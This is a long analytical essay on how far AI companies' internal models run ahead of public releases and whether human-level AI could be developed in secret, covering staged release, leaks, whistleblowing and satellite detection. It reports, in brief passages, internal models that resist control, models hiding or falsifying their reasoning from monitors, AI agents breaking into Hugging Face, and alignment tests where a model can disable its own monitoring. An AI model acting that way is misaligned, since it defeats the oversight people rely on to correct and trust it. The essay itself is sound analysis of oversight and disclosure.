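On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published only a much smaller version. In a May update to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called this approach staged release and defined it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The aim was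 to give people time to study each model and discuss its effects on society before a larger one came out.

That month OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters to the public and gave the two largest versions to partners in AI research and security. Another public version followed in August, and the full model on 5 November, as ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported. Other groups had published larger models by then, so holding GPT-2 back no longer achieved much. OpenAI completed the staged release anyway to give later developers a full example to learn from.

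OpenAI published test scores and writing samples from the full GPT-2 almost nine months before releasing the model, so outsiders knew about it while they waited for access.

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* applied the idea to AGI. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages mainly because of concerns about misuse, but the new argument was about how fast society has to adjust. The company wrote that a gradual transition to AGI "is better than a sudden one" because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It said a gradual transition would also let it learn from its mistakes while the stakes were fairly low, and avoid a situation with only "one shot to get it right". Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* adds that people can prepare better for problems like unemployment or misinformation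 when they have real AIs to think about.

Releasing models more often makes each public step smaller, but it doesn't shorten the time each model spends inside the company before release. Suppose a company's models improve steadily, the company releases one every *R* months, and each has already existed for *L* months when it comes out. The best public model is then *L* months behind the best internal one just after a release, and *L* + *R* months behind just before the next. With a lag of four months and a release every six months, the public is between four and ten months behind. Releasing every two months would reduce the maximum from ten months to six, but no release schedule could bring it below the four-month lag.

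This also assumes that each release is the best model the company has, which isn't always true. In spring 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when it already had the more capable Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview by then. If it had not announced it, customers would still have seen regular releases and had no reason to suspect that a stronger model existed.

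OpenAI's argument also depends on progress being smooth. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump, and that it held GPT-2 back for this reason. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, each of which teaches people how to handle the next. But a company has the most reason to withhold a model when it is far more capable than the last one, so staged release works best when progress is already gradual and may fail when there is a jump.

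### Three dates for each model

Measuring how long a model stays inside a company requires knowing when staff first used it, when the public first heard of it, and when the public could use it. Companies nearly always publish the release date, but they seldom disclose when staff first used the model.

| Model | First internal use | First public mention | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Unknown | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 |
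| GPT-4 | Training ended in August 2022 | 14 March 2023, after months of rumours | 14 March 2023 |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | Unknown | November 2023, in press reports about a project called Q* | 12 September 2024, as a preview |
| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | Unknown | 19 July 2025 | None planned for "several months" |
| Google DeepMind's mathematics olympiad model | Unknown | 21 July 2025 | 1 August 2025, in a weaker version for subscribers |
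| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Late March 2026, through a leak | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Unknown | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5, with some abilities blocked |

After it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI spent seven months testing the model and adding safeguards before releasing it. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Both companies announced their results within days of the contest, before anyone outside could buy a model that good at mathematics.

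Mythos Preview has the fullest record of a model's time inside a company before release. Early in its training, Anthropic saw signs that it would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a model back from its own staff for a 24-hour safety review, then made an early version available internally on 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's February risk report did not discuss the model, and the strongest model it covered was Opus 4.6.

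The public first learned of Mythos through an accidental data leak, nine days before Anthropic confirmed its existence on 7 April, according to *Claude Mythos*, a post on a software developer's blog (alexcloudstar, 2026). Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so Anthropic gave it only to 12 partners, for use in defending software, and later extended access to about 150 more organisations. Mowshowitz called it the first model since GPT-2 to have no public release initially. He thought OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 as a general precaution, without really knowing what it had, while Anthropic was responding to a specific danger.

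On 9 June the public got Fable 5, the first general release from this more powerful tier of models, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which is somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview. The difference is a set of filters that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker Opus model. So the public got roughly this level of general ability 105 days after Anthropic's staff did. (US export controls then made Anthropic withdraw both models for a few weeks.)

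The unfiltered models, including the latest one, are still available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The filters on Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some of the work of building advanced AI, such as setting up pretraining or designing AI chips. Anthropic added the filter on AI development because it worried about speeding up other developers who might have weaker safeguards. This filter doesn't affect most AI research, but it covers some of the abilities that matter most for an intelligence explosion, so independent researchers can't fully test those abilities on the version they can buy.

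### Kokotajlo's estimate

In a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo guesses that the lag is three to nine months but gives no data. His guess concerns the lag before announcement, not public access, so it should be compared with the date when outsiders learn of the ability.

On that definition, GPT-4 took about seven months, well within Kokotajlo's range. Mythos Preview was officially announced after six weeks, half his minimum, and the leak came even sooner. But GPT-4's time is measured from the end of training, while Mythos Preview's is measured from when an early version became available to staff generally. A small team must have worked with the model before then. If that team had it for seven weeks, the total would be three months and Kokotajlo's estimate would hold.

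The o1 case is harder to interpret. Nearly ten months passed between the first press reports about Q* and the release of o1-preview, but Q* was a research method, and outsiders can't tell when it first produced a model as good as o1. The gaps were probably short for the olympiad models, because the contest problems were new that July and nobody could have known earlier how well a model would do on them. But the models could have been that good at mathematics for some time before the contest.

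The table is also biased towards short lags, because it can only include models that outsiders eventually heard about. If a company has used a model for a year without mentioning it, the model is missing from the table. Kokotajlo's range is therefore a reasonable guess about models that companies went on to announce, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how long a company could stay silent. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to try to keep it secret for longer than usual.

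### Are the lags growing?

Only GPT-4 and the Mythos models have both a starting date and a date when the public got something comparable. The wait was about seven months for GPT-4 and three and a half for the Mythos models. Two cases can't establish a trend, especially when they come from different companies and the waits are measured from different events.

Even if the wait has halved, the public may be no better informed, because AI now improves faster. The time horizons METR measures doubled about every 196 days over its whole record. At that rate, the best internal models could get ahead by a factor of about 2.1 during GPT-4's seven-month wait. For the 105 days before Fable 5, METR's more recent doubling times of 131 and 89 days give factors of 1.7 and 2.3. These are estimates from general trends, and nobody measured the gaps directly, but they suggest that shorter waits have roughly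 offset faster progress.

*If it's not safe for the public*, a post by Brinton dated 24 November 2026, gives a more direct estimate. Brinton used the chart in METR's assessment to compare Anthropic's best internal model with its best public one on each day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points on AECI, Anthropic's in-house capability index, or 5.4 allowing for the weeks when Fable was unavailable. On the public index, GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released 14 months earlier. If the two scales are similar, 5 points would be three and a half months of progress at that pace, or less than two months at twice that pace.

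That lead is modest, but it may be an underestimate because METR's dates leave out any period when only a few employees could use a model. Brinton's comparison also stops in September, so it omits the autumn's internal models.

When one company withholds a model, the public can also learn what that level of AI is like once a competitor releases an equally good one. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* found that Mythos Preview's cybersecurity abilities were at most a few weeks ahead of what recent progress would predict. On every comparable cybersecurity test, it was about level with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released publicly. Competition shortens the public's wait only as long as at least one leading company keeps releasing its best models.

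In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to widen, both because progress is speeding up and because the delay before release will probably grow. Before a release, a company has to build filters, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers, deal with lawyers and publicity, and train the model for tasks its own researchers don't need, such as making slide decks. This work takes effort away from building the next model. Patel also thinks that new releases could become unpopular as they threaten more jobs, and that the income from them will seem small compared with what a company could gain by reaching superintelligence first.

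There is some evidence that a head start is valuable. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming product Codex, wrote in September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as adding that the jump in productivity let his team bring some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's account of his own team, but if others in the company see it the same way, each month of delay benefits OpenAI as well as costing it sales.

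The limited evidence suggests that people now wait less time than they did for GPT-4 to get some version of a new model, but longer to get the unrestricted version. Mythos Preview never had an unrestricted release. Outsiders could learn much more about these delays if more companies published the date staff first used each model. Anthropic gave that date for Mythos Preview, but for Mythos 5 it mentions only "extensive internal use" before the release.

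### The models that staff think are too dangerous to release

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models (Mills 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. People at both companies are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some think the safety problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

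Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but they are anonymous, and alarmed employees are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. "Far more powerful" also can't be converted into months or index points. It could describe a lead not much larger than the one Brinton calculated, or a much bigger one that opened up in the autumn.

OpenAI responded that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. It also said that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly, and that it had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. In the responses Mills quotes, neither company disputes that it has much stronger models than the ones it sells.

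OpenAI's reply implies longer delays before release, whatever happens in the debate about internal-only models. The technical problems Mills describes also suggest longer delays. Researchers used to monitor a model by reading the reasoning it wrote out before answering, but her sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a misleading version of it. A company that can't trust this evidence will need other tests before it releases a model, and those will take time to develop.

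Mills also writes that the internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. This suggests that they are not superintelligent, but one of them could still be at human level, because an AI that only matched skilled people at almost everything would also fit her description. Other evidence makes it unlikely that last summer's models were at human level. Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 did not seem close to being able to replace its research scientists and engineers, particularly the senior ones, and OpenAI's agents still needed help with most of their longer tasks in October. Neither finding covers the newest models, which were the ones that worried Mills's sources.

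### Announcing what a model can do without releasing it

Companies have told the public a good deal about models that nobody outside can use. Four days before the Axios story, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased research version of Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. The 2025 olympiad results were an earlier case. Anthropic also published more than 200 pages of test results and safety findings for Mythos Preview on the day it announced that the model would not be available to the public.

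This is good evidence that a company can stop releasing models and still talk about them publicly. Impressive results attract customers, investors and staff, so companies have strong reasons to publish them. Anyone who followed the news in November 2026 knew that both companies had models capable of extraordinary mathematics, even if they had no account that could run one.

A published proof shows that a model can do at least one very hard thing, but it is weaker evidence that the public would hear about human-level AI. The proof doesn't show what else the model can do, how often it fails, how much help it had, or how long the company had the model before somebody tried it on that problem. The company also decides which results to publish, so outsiders see the successes in fields where success is good publicity.

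Claims about mathematics are also unusually easy to check. Alpöge's proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the people who maintain Lean certified it the next day without access to Claude. There is no similar way to check a claim that an AI can do the work of a research team. Outsiders would need to use the model, watch it being used, or see internal records of the sort that Anthropic mostly redacted from METR's assessment. Companies have therefore been most open about abilities like mathematics and much less so about AI research, where human-level performance would matter most for what came next.

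### Staged release without the final stage

OpenAI never promised to release everything, and in 2023 it warned that it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. In its later statement on safety, it listed alternatives, including limiting a model to trusted users and releasing tools or technologies the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Mills describes some insiders who now favour a similar approach, in which companies keep their strongest models internal and offer outsiders products for business, science or mathematics.

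Under such a policy, people could still benefit from the AI's work, but they would lose the gradual experience with stronger models that was the main argument for staged release. They would be adapting to an older model while the internal ones continued to improve. If horizons double every four months and a company releases nothing stronger, its internal models get ahead by a further factor of eight after one year and 64 after two. A release or a leak at that point would produce the sudden arrival that OpenAI wanted to avoid.

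Disclosure could provide some of the benefits that release used to. Kokotajlo suggests that companies commit in advance to publishing their best internal scores once their models pass an agreed level. He also suggests they give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model in internal use. The scores alone would reveal the arrival of human-level AI, if the tests could still distinguish a human-level system from a weaker one. They would do less to help society adapt, since few people change their plans because of a test score.

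Brinton and Patel would instead restrict what companies can do with an unreleased model. Brinton wants companies to use only publicly released models for their research. Patel builds on a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a waiting period before a company can use a new model to develop a better one. Patel would require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days during that period. He argues that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public should trust it even less to build its successor, because any flaws could carry over into later models.

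If Fable 5 counts as the public release of Mythos, Patel's rule would have allowed Anthropic to use Mythos for AI research only from 7 September, more than six months after staff first got access to Mythos Preview. The rule would certainly reduce the gap between insiders and the public, but it would be expensive for the companies, and they would probably resist it.

Patel argues that the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. Mythos Preview doesn't quite fit this argument, because Anthropic withheld it mainly to keep outsiders from using it to attack software, and a company can reasonably worry much less about its own employees doing that. The argument is stronger for models that nobody can reliably control, which are the ones Mills's sources describe.

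A company could also follow the rule and still give outsiders 90 days with a model whose most important ability, doing advanced AI research, they couldn't test. Patel accepts that it might be sensible for the public version to refuse that work, so that foreign competitors can't use the model to catch up during the waiting period. Fable 5 already blocks some of that work.

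## Whether human-level AI could be built in secret

Companies told the public about GPT-4, Mythos Preview and the olympiad models because they eventually wanted people to know. A company with human-level AI might want to keep it secret. It would then have to stop its employees and investors from talking, stay ahead of rivals and spies, and leave no physical signs that would reveal the work.

### Why a company might say nothing

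In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would fear public backlash and chaos, and would expect competitors to race harder once the news was out. He thinks they might also privately worry that someone would shut the project down. He compares them to the managers of the Manhattan Project, who hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off its funding.

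Governments give a company two more reasons for secrecy. A foreign state that stole a model capable of AI research could use it to catch up quickly, so the company would have a security reason to tell few people what the model could do. The company might also worry that its own government would nationalise it or take control of the model.

A company has less reason to publicise its results if the most valuable use of a model is to build the next one. It also has less need to attract recruits when AI does most of the research.

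Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race worse, but he now expects rivals to go about as fast as they can whatever they hear. If he is right, one of the motives for secrecy is weak, because a company gains little by hiding its progress from rivals. Its leaders may disagree with him, though, and they would make the decision.

He does expect them to tell the White House. If an employee raised the alarm and the president knew nothing about the project, the government might shut it down. But a president who already knew about it, and had agreed that China must not get the technology, would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. So telling a few officials could help a company keep the secret from everyone else.

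### Fewer people, more AI workers

Two Google projects became public in 2018 after employees objected to them: Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Kokotajlo thinks an AGI project could involve fewer people than either, because AI would do much of the research.

AI workers are also easier to keep quiet. A company can log everything an AI agent does, cut it off from the internet and erase what it has stored after each task. Few human researchers would accept similar controls. The company could use AI to search its remaining human employees' computers for signs of a leak, and keep likely objectors away from sensitive work. It could also give each person an AI assistant that passes on only the results that person needs. Dividing staff into sealed-off teams normally slows research, but such assistants might prevent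 much of the slowdown.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of people who know the secret matters. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in any given month, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance that the secret lasts *t* months is 0.999^(*nt*).

| People who know | Secret lasts 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 91% | 84% | 70% |
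| 300 | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.01% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The leak rate is invented, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful. Replacing nine-tenths of a 300-person team with AI raises the chance of going six months without a leak from about one in six to five in six. Real leaks also aren't independent. A frightening safety problem could lead many people to talk at about the same time, as more than two dozen did to Axios in November. A threat of prosecution could keep everyone silent.

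Today's companies are much closer to the bottom row than the top. Anthropic gave most of its employees access to Mythos Preview within weeks of the first signs that it was unusual. A company that wanted to keep its next model within a group of 30 would have to stop giving most employees access, and the researchers who lost access, or whose chips went to another team, would wonder why.

AI workers could also expose a secret project by accident, even if all its human staff kept quiet. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any employee deciding to reveal anything. Someone can accept the whole argument about motives and AI workers and still think a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely, but plausible enough to worry about.

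### Investors and customers

Frontier AI is too expensive to finance quietly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Investors who fund several gigawatts want to know what their money is buying, and some of what they learn appears in public documents. For example, Anthropic disclosed in a filing to sell shares that it might soon reach its threshold for automated research.

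A company could raise money without showing its best model publicly, though. It could keep selling a weaker one, brief a few large investors in confidence, or give limited access to clients such as trading firms, which pay a lot for slightly better analysis. Most of the building would also have happened before an intelligence explosion began. A company that needs money would find it hard to stay silent for years, but it could easily do so for six months between two rounds of fundraising.

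A company might also need customers to train its AI. Kokotajlo admits that secrecy would be difficult if AGI had to learn continuously from millions of conversations with users. But much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, which doesn't require customers.

### What satellites can see

The data centres themselves are nearly impossible to hide. Epoch AI calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity for a city the size of Seattle. Construction takes about two years and a few thousand workers from many organisations. Epoch AI therefore calls the popular comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt".

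AI chips produce so much heat that most sites need large cooling units outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's analysts count the units, estimate each one's capacity from the number and size of its fans, and divide the total by an allowance for heat from other equipment. The result is roughly the power available to the computers. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. They also use backup generator permits, which local governments often publish.

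The method has large errors. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it estimates at 1,000 MW could easily have 1,300 MW. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 MW, so the extra 300 MW would run about 230,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%). Sites below 100 MW are easier to miss, and Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside.

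Still, a company that wanted to hide human-level AI wouldn't need a hidden building, because it could redirect computing power it already had. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s in 2025, with about half used for research and training and half for serving customers. If OpenAI had moved a tenth of the customers' share to research, its researchers would have gained the equivalent of 85,000 H100s without any change visible in satellite images. That is slightly more computing power than Huawei's entire campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China.

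Images can show whether a site is running by capturing water vapour above a cooling tower or the blur of a moving fan, but a chip gives off similar heat whoever is using it. Outsiders often don't know which company is renting a building, let alone what the company is using it for.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that more detailed power readings could distinguish AI development from deployment. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while customer demand tends to follow the time of day. But utilities and data-centre operators hold those readings, and even accurate readings would miss the most important case, AI agents doing research for their developer. These agents run in much the same way as agents writing software for customers, so an entire automated research department could look like ordinary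 customer use.

In principle, analysts could look for a company with far more chips than it needs to serve its customers. But they would have to know how many people use each product and how much computing each answer takes, and companies keep most of that private.

Early research is even harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a site drawing around 0.1 MW has no distinctive power signature, since a hospital or a large supermarket can use as much. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a company would need a visible data centre to find out whether it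 had discovered a route to human-level AI.

### Rivals and spies

Bergal (2020) observed in *AGI in a vulnerable world* that large organisations made most of the frontier progress, but smaller teams soon reproduced their results with far fewer resources. She also doubted that AI labs could keep software secret from determined, well-funded thieves. If both points still hold, nobody could keep human-level AI to themselves for long.

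Other developers are still fairly close behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. That gap doesn't account for closed models that companies haven't released. If those internal models are another two to three and a half months ahead, as the earlier estimate for Anthropic suggests, a model as good as today's best internal one would be available for anyone to download about six to eight months from now.

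On those figures, one company could keep human-level AI to itself for half a year but probably not for three years. That estimate would be too short if AI-driven research let the leader widen its lead. Competition might also fail to inform the public, because two companies could reach human level at about the same time and both say nothing for the same reasons.

Foreign intelligence services could also discover the project, and Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to do so. But spy agencies rarely publish the secrets they discover, because doing so could expose their sources. Spying therefore makes it less likely that human-level AI would stay hidden from everyone outside the project, but does very little to ensure that the public would find out.

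### The atomic bomb and public-key cryptography

The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, compares its workforce and plant to those of the American car industry. Yet the public did not learn about it until 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* recounts that Congress authorised $800 million for the atomic bomb in 1944 without realising it. A few congressional leaders did know, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, and they helped hide the money in larger spending bills. Truman, then a senator, began asking about the costs, but the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. The War Department also refused to let Truman's committee visit the plant at Pasco, Washington.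 By 1945 other members were growing impatient with a huge project that nobody would explain to them.

The Soviet Union knew far more. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave it details of the bomb's design. Yet people guarding a secret may not know that it has leaked. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the project's own 1944 history, which claimed that investigators had stopped spies from passing on any substantial information.

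A halt in publication can also be a clue to secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin to urge a bomb programme.

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept a much smaller secret for far longer. James Ellis, who worked there, showed in 1970 that people could exchange private messages without first agreeing on a secret key. In this system, known as public-key cryptography, one key, which anyone may see, locks the message, and a different, private key unlocks it. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another approach the next year. GCHQ didn't reveal any of this until December 1997.

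By then the technique was protecting much of the internet, because outsiders had discovered it too. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and in 1977 three researchers at MIT devised essentially the same system as Cocks. GCHQ kept its role secret for more than two decades but had the practical method to itself for only about four years.

Human-level AI would need enormous facilities, as the atomic bomb did. But the Manhattan Project had to conceal the purpose of its factories, while an AI company can truthfully say that its data centres serve customers. The crucial advance might be an idea that a few people understand, as GCHQ's discovery was. But GCHQ's staff worked under the Official Secrets Act, and the agency made little practical use of the discovery. A company would want to use human-level AI constantly, and people might notice the effects, such as products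 improving much faster than before.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

A more recent secret involved AI companies directly. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

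Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact discovery dates.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the companies and the administration had been privately discussing the encryption weaknesses since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that they hadn't broken the encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The article also said that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. Two days later, the NSA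 disputed such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The public therefore knows that the weaknesses exist, but not what they are, when the companies found them or what the government asked for.

If the discussions began between June and August, the secret lasted three to six months, which is within the three to nine months that Kokotajlo guesses for new capabilities in general. At least two competing companies and several parts of the government kept the secret until an official warning ended it. Shortly before the warning, rumours spread that something was happening, though they were apparently wrong about what it was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes speculation that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption.

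This is good evidence that AI companies and officials can jointly hide an important capability for months, but weaker evidence that they could hide human-level AI. A few researchers can keep a mathematical finding to themselves, while a model that does most of a company's work would be hard to hide from its staff. But the government had a reason to go public about this finding, since banks and other organisations won't replace their encryption unless someone warns them, and it might have no such reason to announce human-level AI.

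Caputo and colleagues report that cryptocurrencies plunged after the partial disclosure and that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Officials could conclude that they should explain more next time or wait longer before saying anything.

VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. If so, some officials would probably learn of human-level AI early, which makes a fully hidden arrival less likely. But they kept quiet about the encryption for months, so the public shouldn't expect to hear soon afterwards.

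### Could an employee raise the alarm?

Legal protection for employees who speak out is patchy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group that qualifies. The act covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many of the engineers who would see a new model first.

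In September, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The European Union planned to extend its general whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act from August 2026.

The US still had no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers in August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch reviewed the proposals in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and reaching human-level AI without telling anyone is not in itself a crime. Sayidali and colleagues write that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage,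 though no law had forced it to.

These channels also lead to officials rather than the public. An employee could follow the California procedure and the attorney general could investigate without anyone else hearing about the AI. Kokotajlo would go further and let employees criticise their company's safety case on social media without asking permission.

Scher suggests paying people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But an AI researcher whose shares are worth millions might need a large reward, especially if the disclosure would lower the value of those shares.

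An employee willing to speak out would still have to be believed. A researcher who announced that an intelligence explosion had begun would sound much like the people who have been saying so for years, and OpenAI's president has already said publicly that AGI is here. Each false rumour also gives the public another reason to ignore the next warning.

The most convincing evidence would be something outsiders can check without trusting the employee. A computer-checked proof meets that standard, but it shows only mathematical ability. To show that an AI could do a research team's job, the employee would probably need complete logs of long projects, including the failures, so that nobody could suspect them of picking only lucky successes. Test scores and internal messages would help if there were enough of them to check against one another. A few screenshots would prove little now that AI can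 fabricate them. Several witnesses from different teams would be better than one, and confirmation from an outside evaluator would be better still.

Logs and internal messages are the strongest evidence, but they are also the riskiest to take. They contain trade secrets, and an employee who copied them could face a lawsuit or prosecution. The Mythos leak was an accident, so nobody had to take that risk. Anthropic also confirmed that the model existed, whereas a company determined to keep its model secret could refuse to comment.

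### Projects run by states

Unlike companies, governments can keep work secret by classifying research, prosecuting people who talk about it and building on military land. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. One such reactor could power 100,000 H100s without drawing from the public grid.

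A very large state project would still be visible. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that the Manhattan Project's peak share of American GDP would be about $122 billion today. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 3.2 gigawatts of computing equipment. Foreign satellites would find the sites, though the American public might hear only that the government was building data centres. The government could avoid revealing even that by taking over companies' existing data centres.

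Scher thinks covert AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs that leave much of a physical trace. But perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough that an intelligence agency could notice when some of them changed jobs or stopped publishing, as Flyorov noticed that nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. This would work less well as AI took over the research.

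China's data centres are less well documented than America's. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found that published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15, and their own count was more than 24 GW. Huawei's AI buildings at Horinger can power up to 286 MW of computing equipment, about 1% of that count. A state project of similar size could therefore be hard to distinguish from other data centres.

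China's main limitation is its supply of chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the Horinger campus has about 7% as much computing power as Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. By the end of March, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, each equal to roughly three-quarters of an H100. If the Chinese government had secretly collected all of them, it would have had about 690,000 H100 equivalents, or 60% of Colossus 2's computing power. Older Huawei chips and Nvidia chips would add to the total, but thousands of Chinese customers would notice that their chips were missing.

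Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so if they all stopped, foreign analysts would want to know why. A secret Chinese project therefore looks unlikely to develop human-level AI from scratch well before the American companies do, as long as the chip shortage lasts. Stealing a finished model would be easier to conceal, because the thieves would need only enough chips to run it, not to train it.

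## Testing, government access and disclosure rules

An employee who exposes a secret model takes a large personal risk, so it matters whether outsiders would learn about the model anyway. They could learn about it by testing it, or because a law requires the developer to report on it.

### How a pre-deployment test works

In pre-deployment testing, developers and outside evaluators check a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. A capability test measures the most a model can do. To measure hacking, for example, testers might put the model in a sealed-off network with the usual tools and record how often it breaks into the target machines. They let it reason at length and try many times. They prefer a version without trained-in refusals, because a model that declines a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. The developer then compares the results with the thresholds in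 its safety policy.

An alignment test checks what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave. For example, testers might give the model a routine job on a company's computers, leave it a way to switch off its own monitoring, and see whether it does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run alignment tests on several Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such tests as "still nascent".

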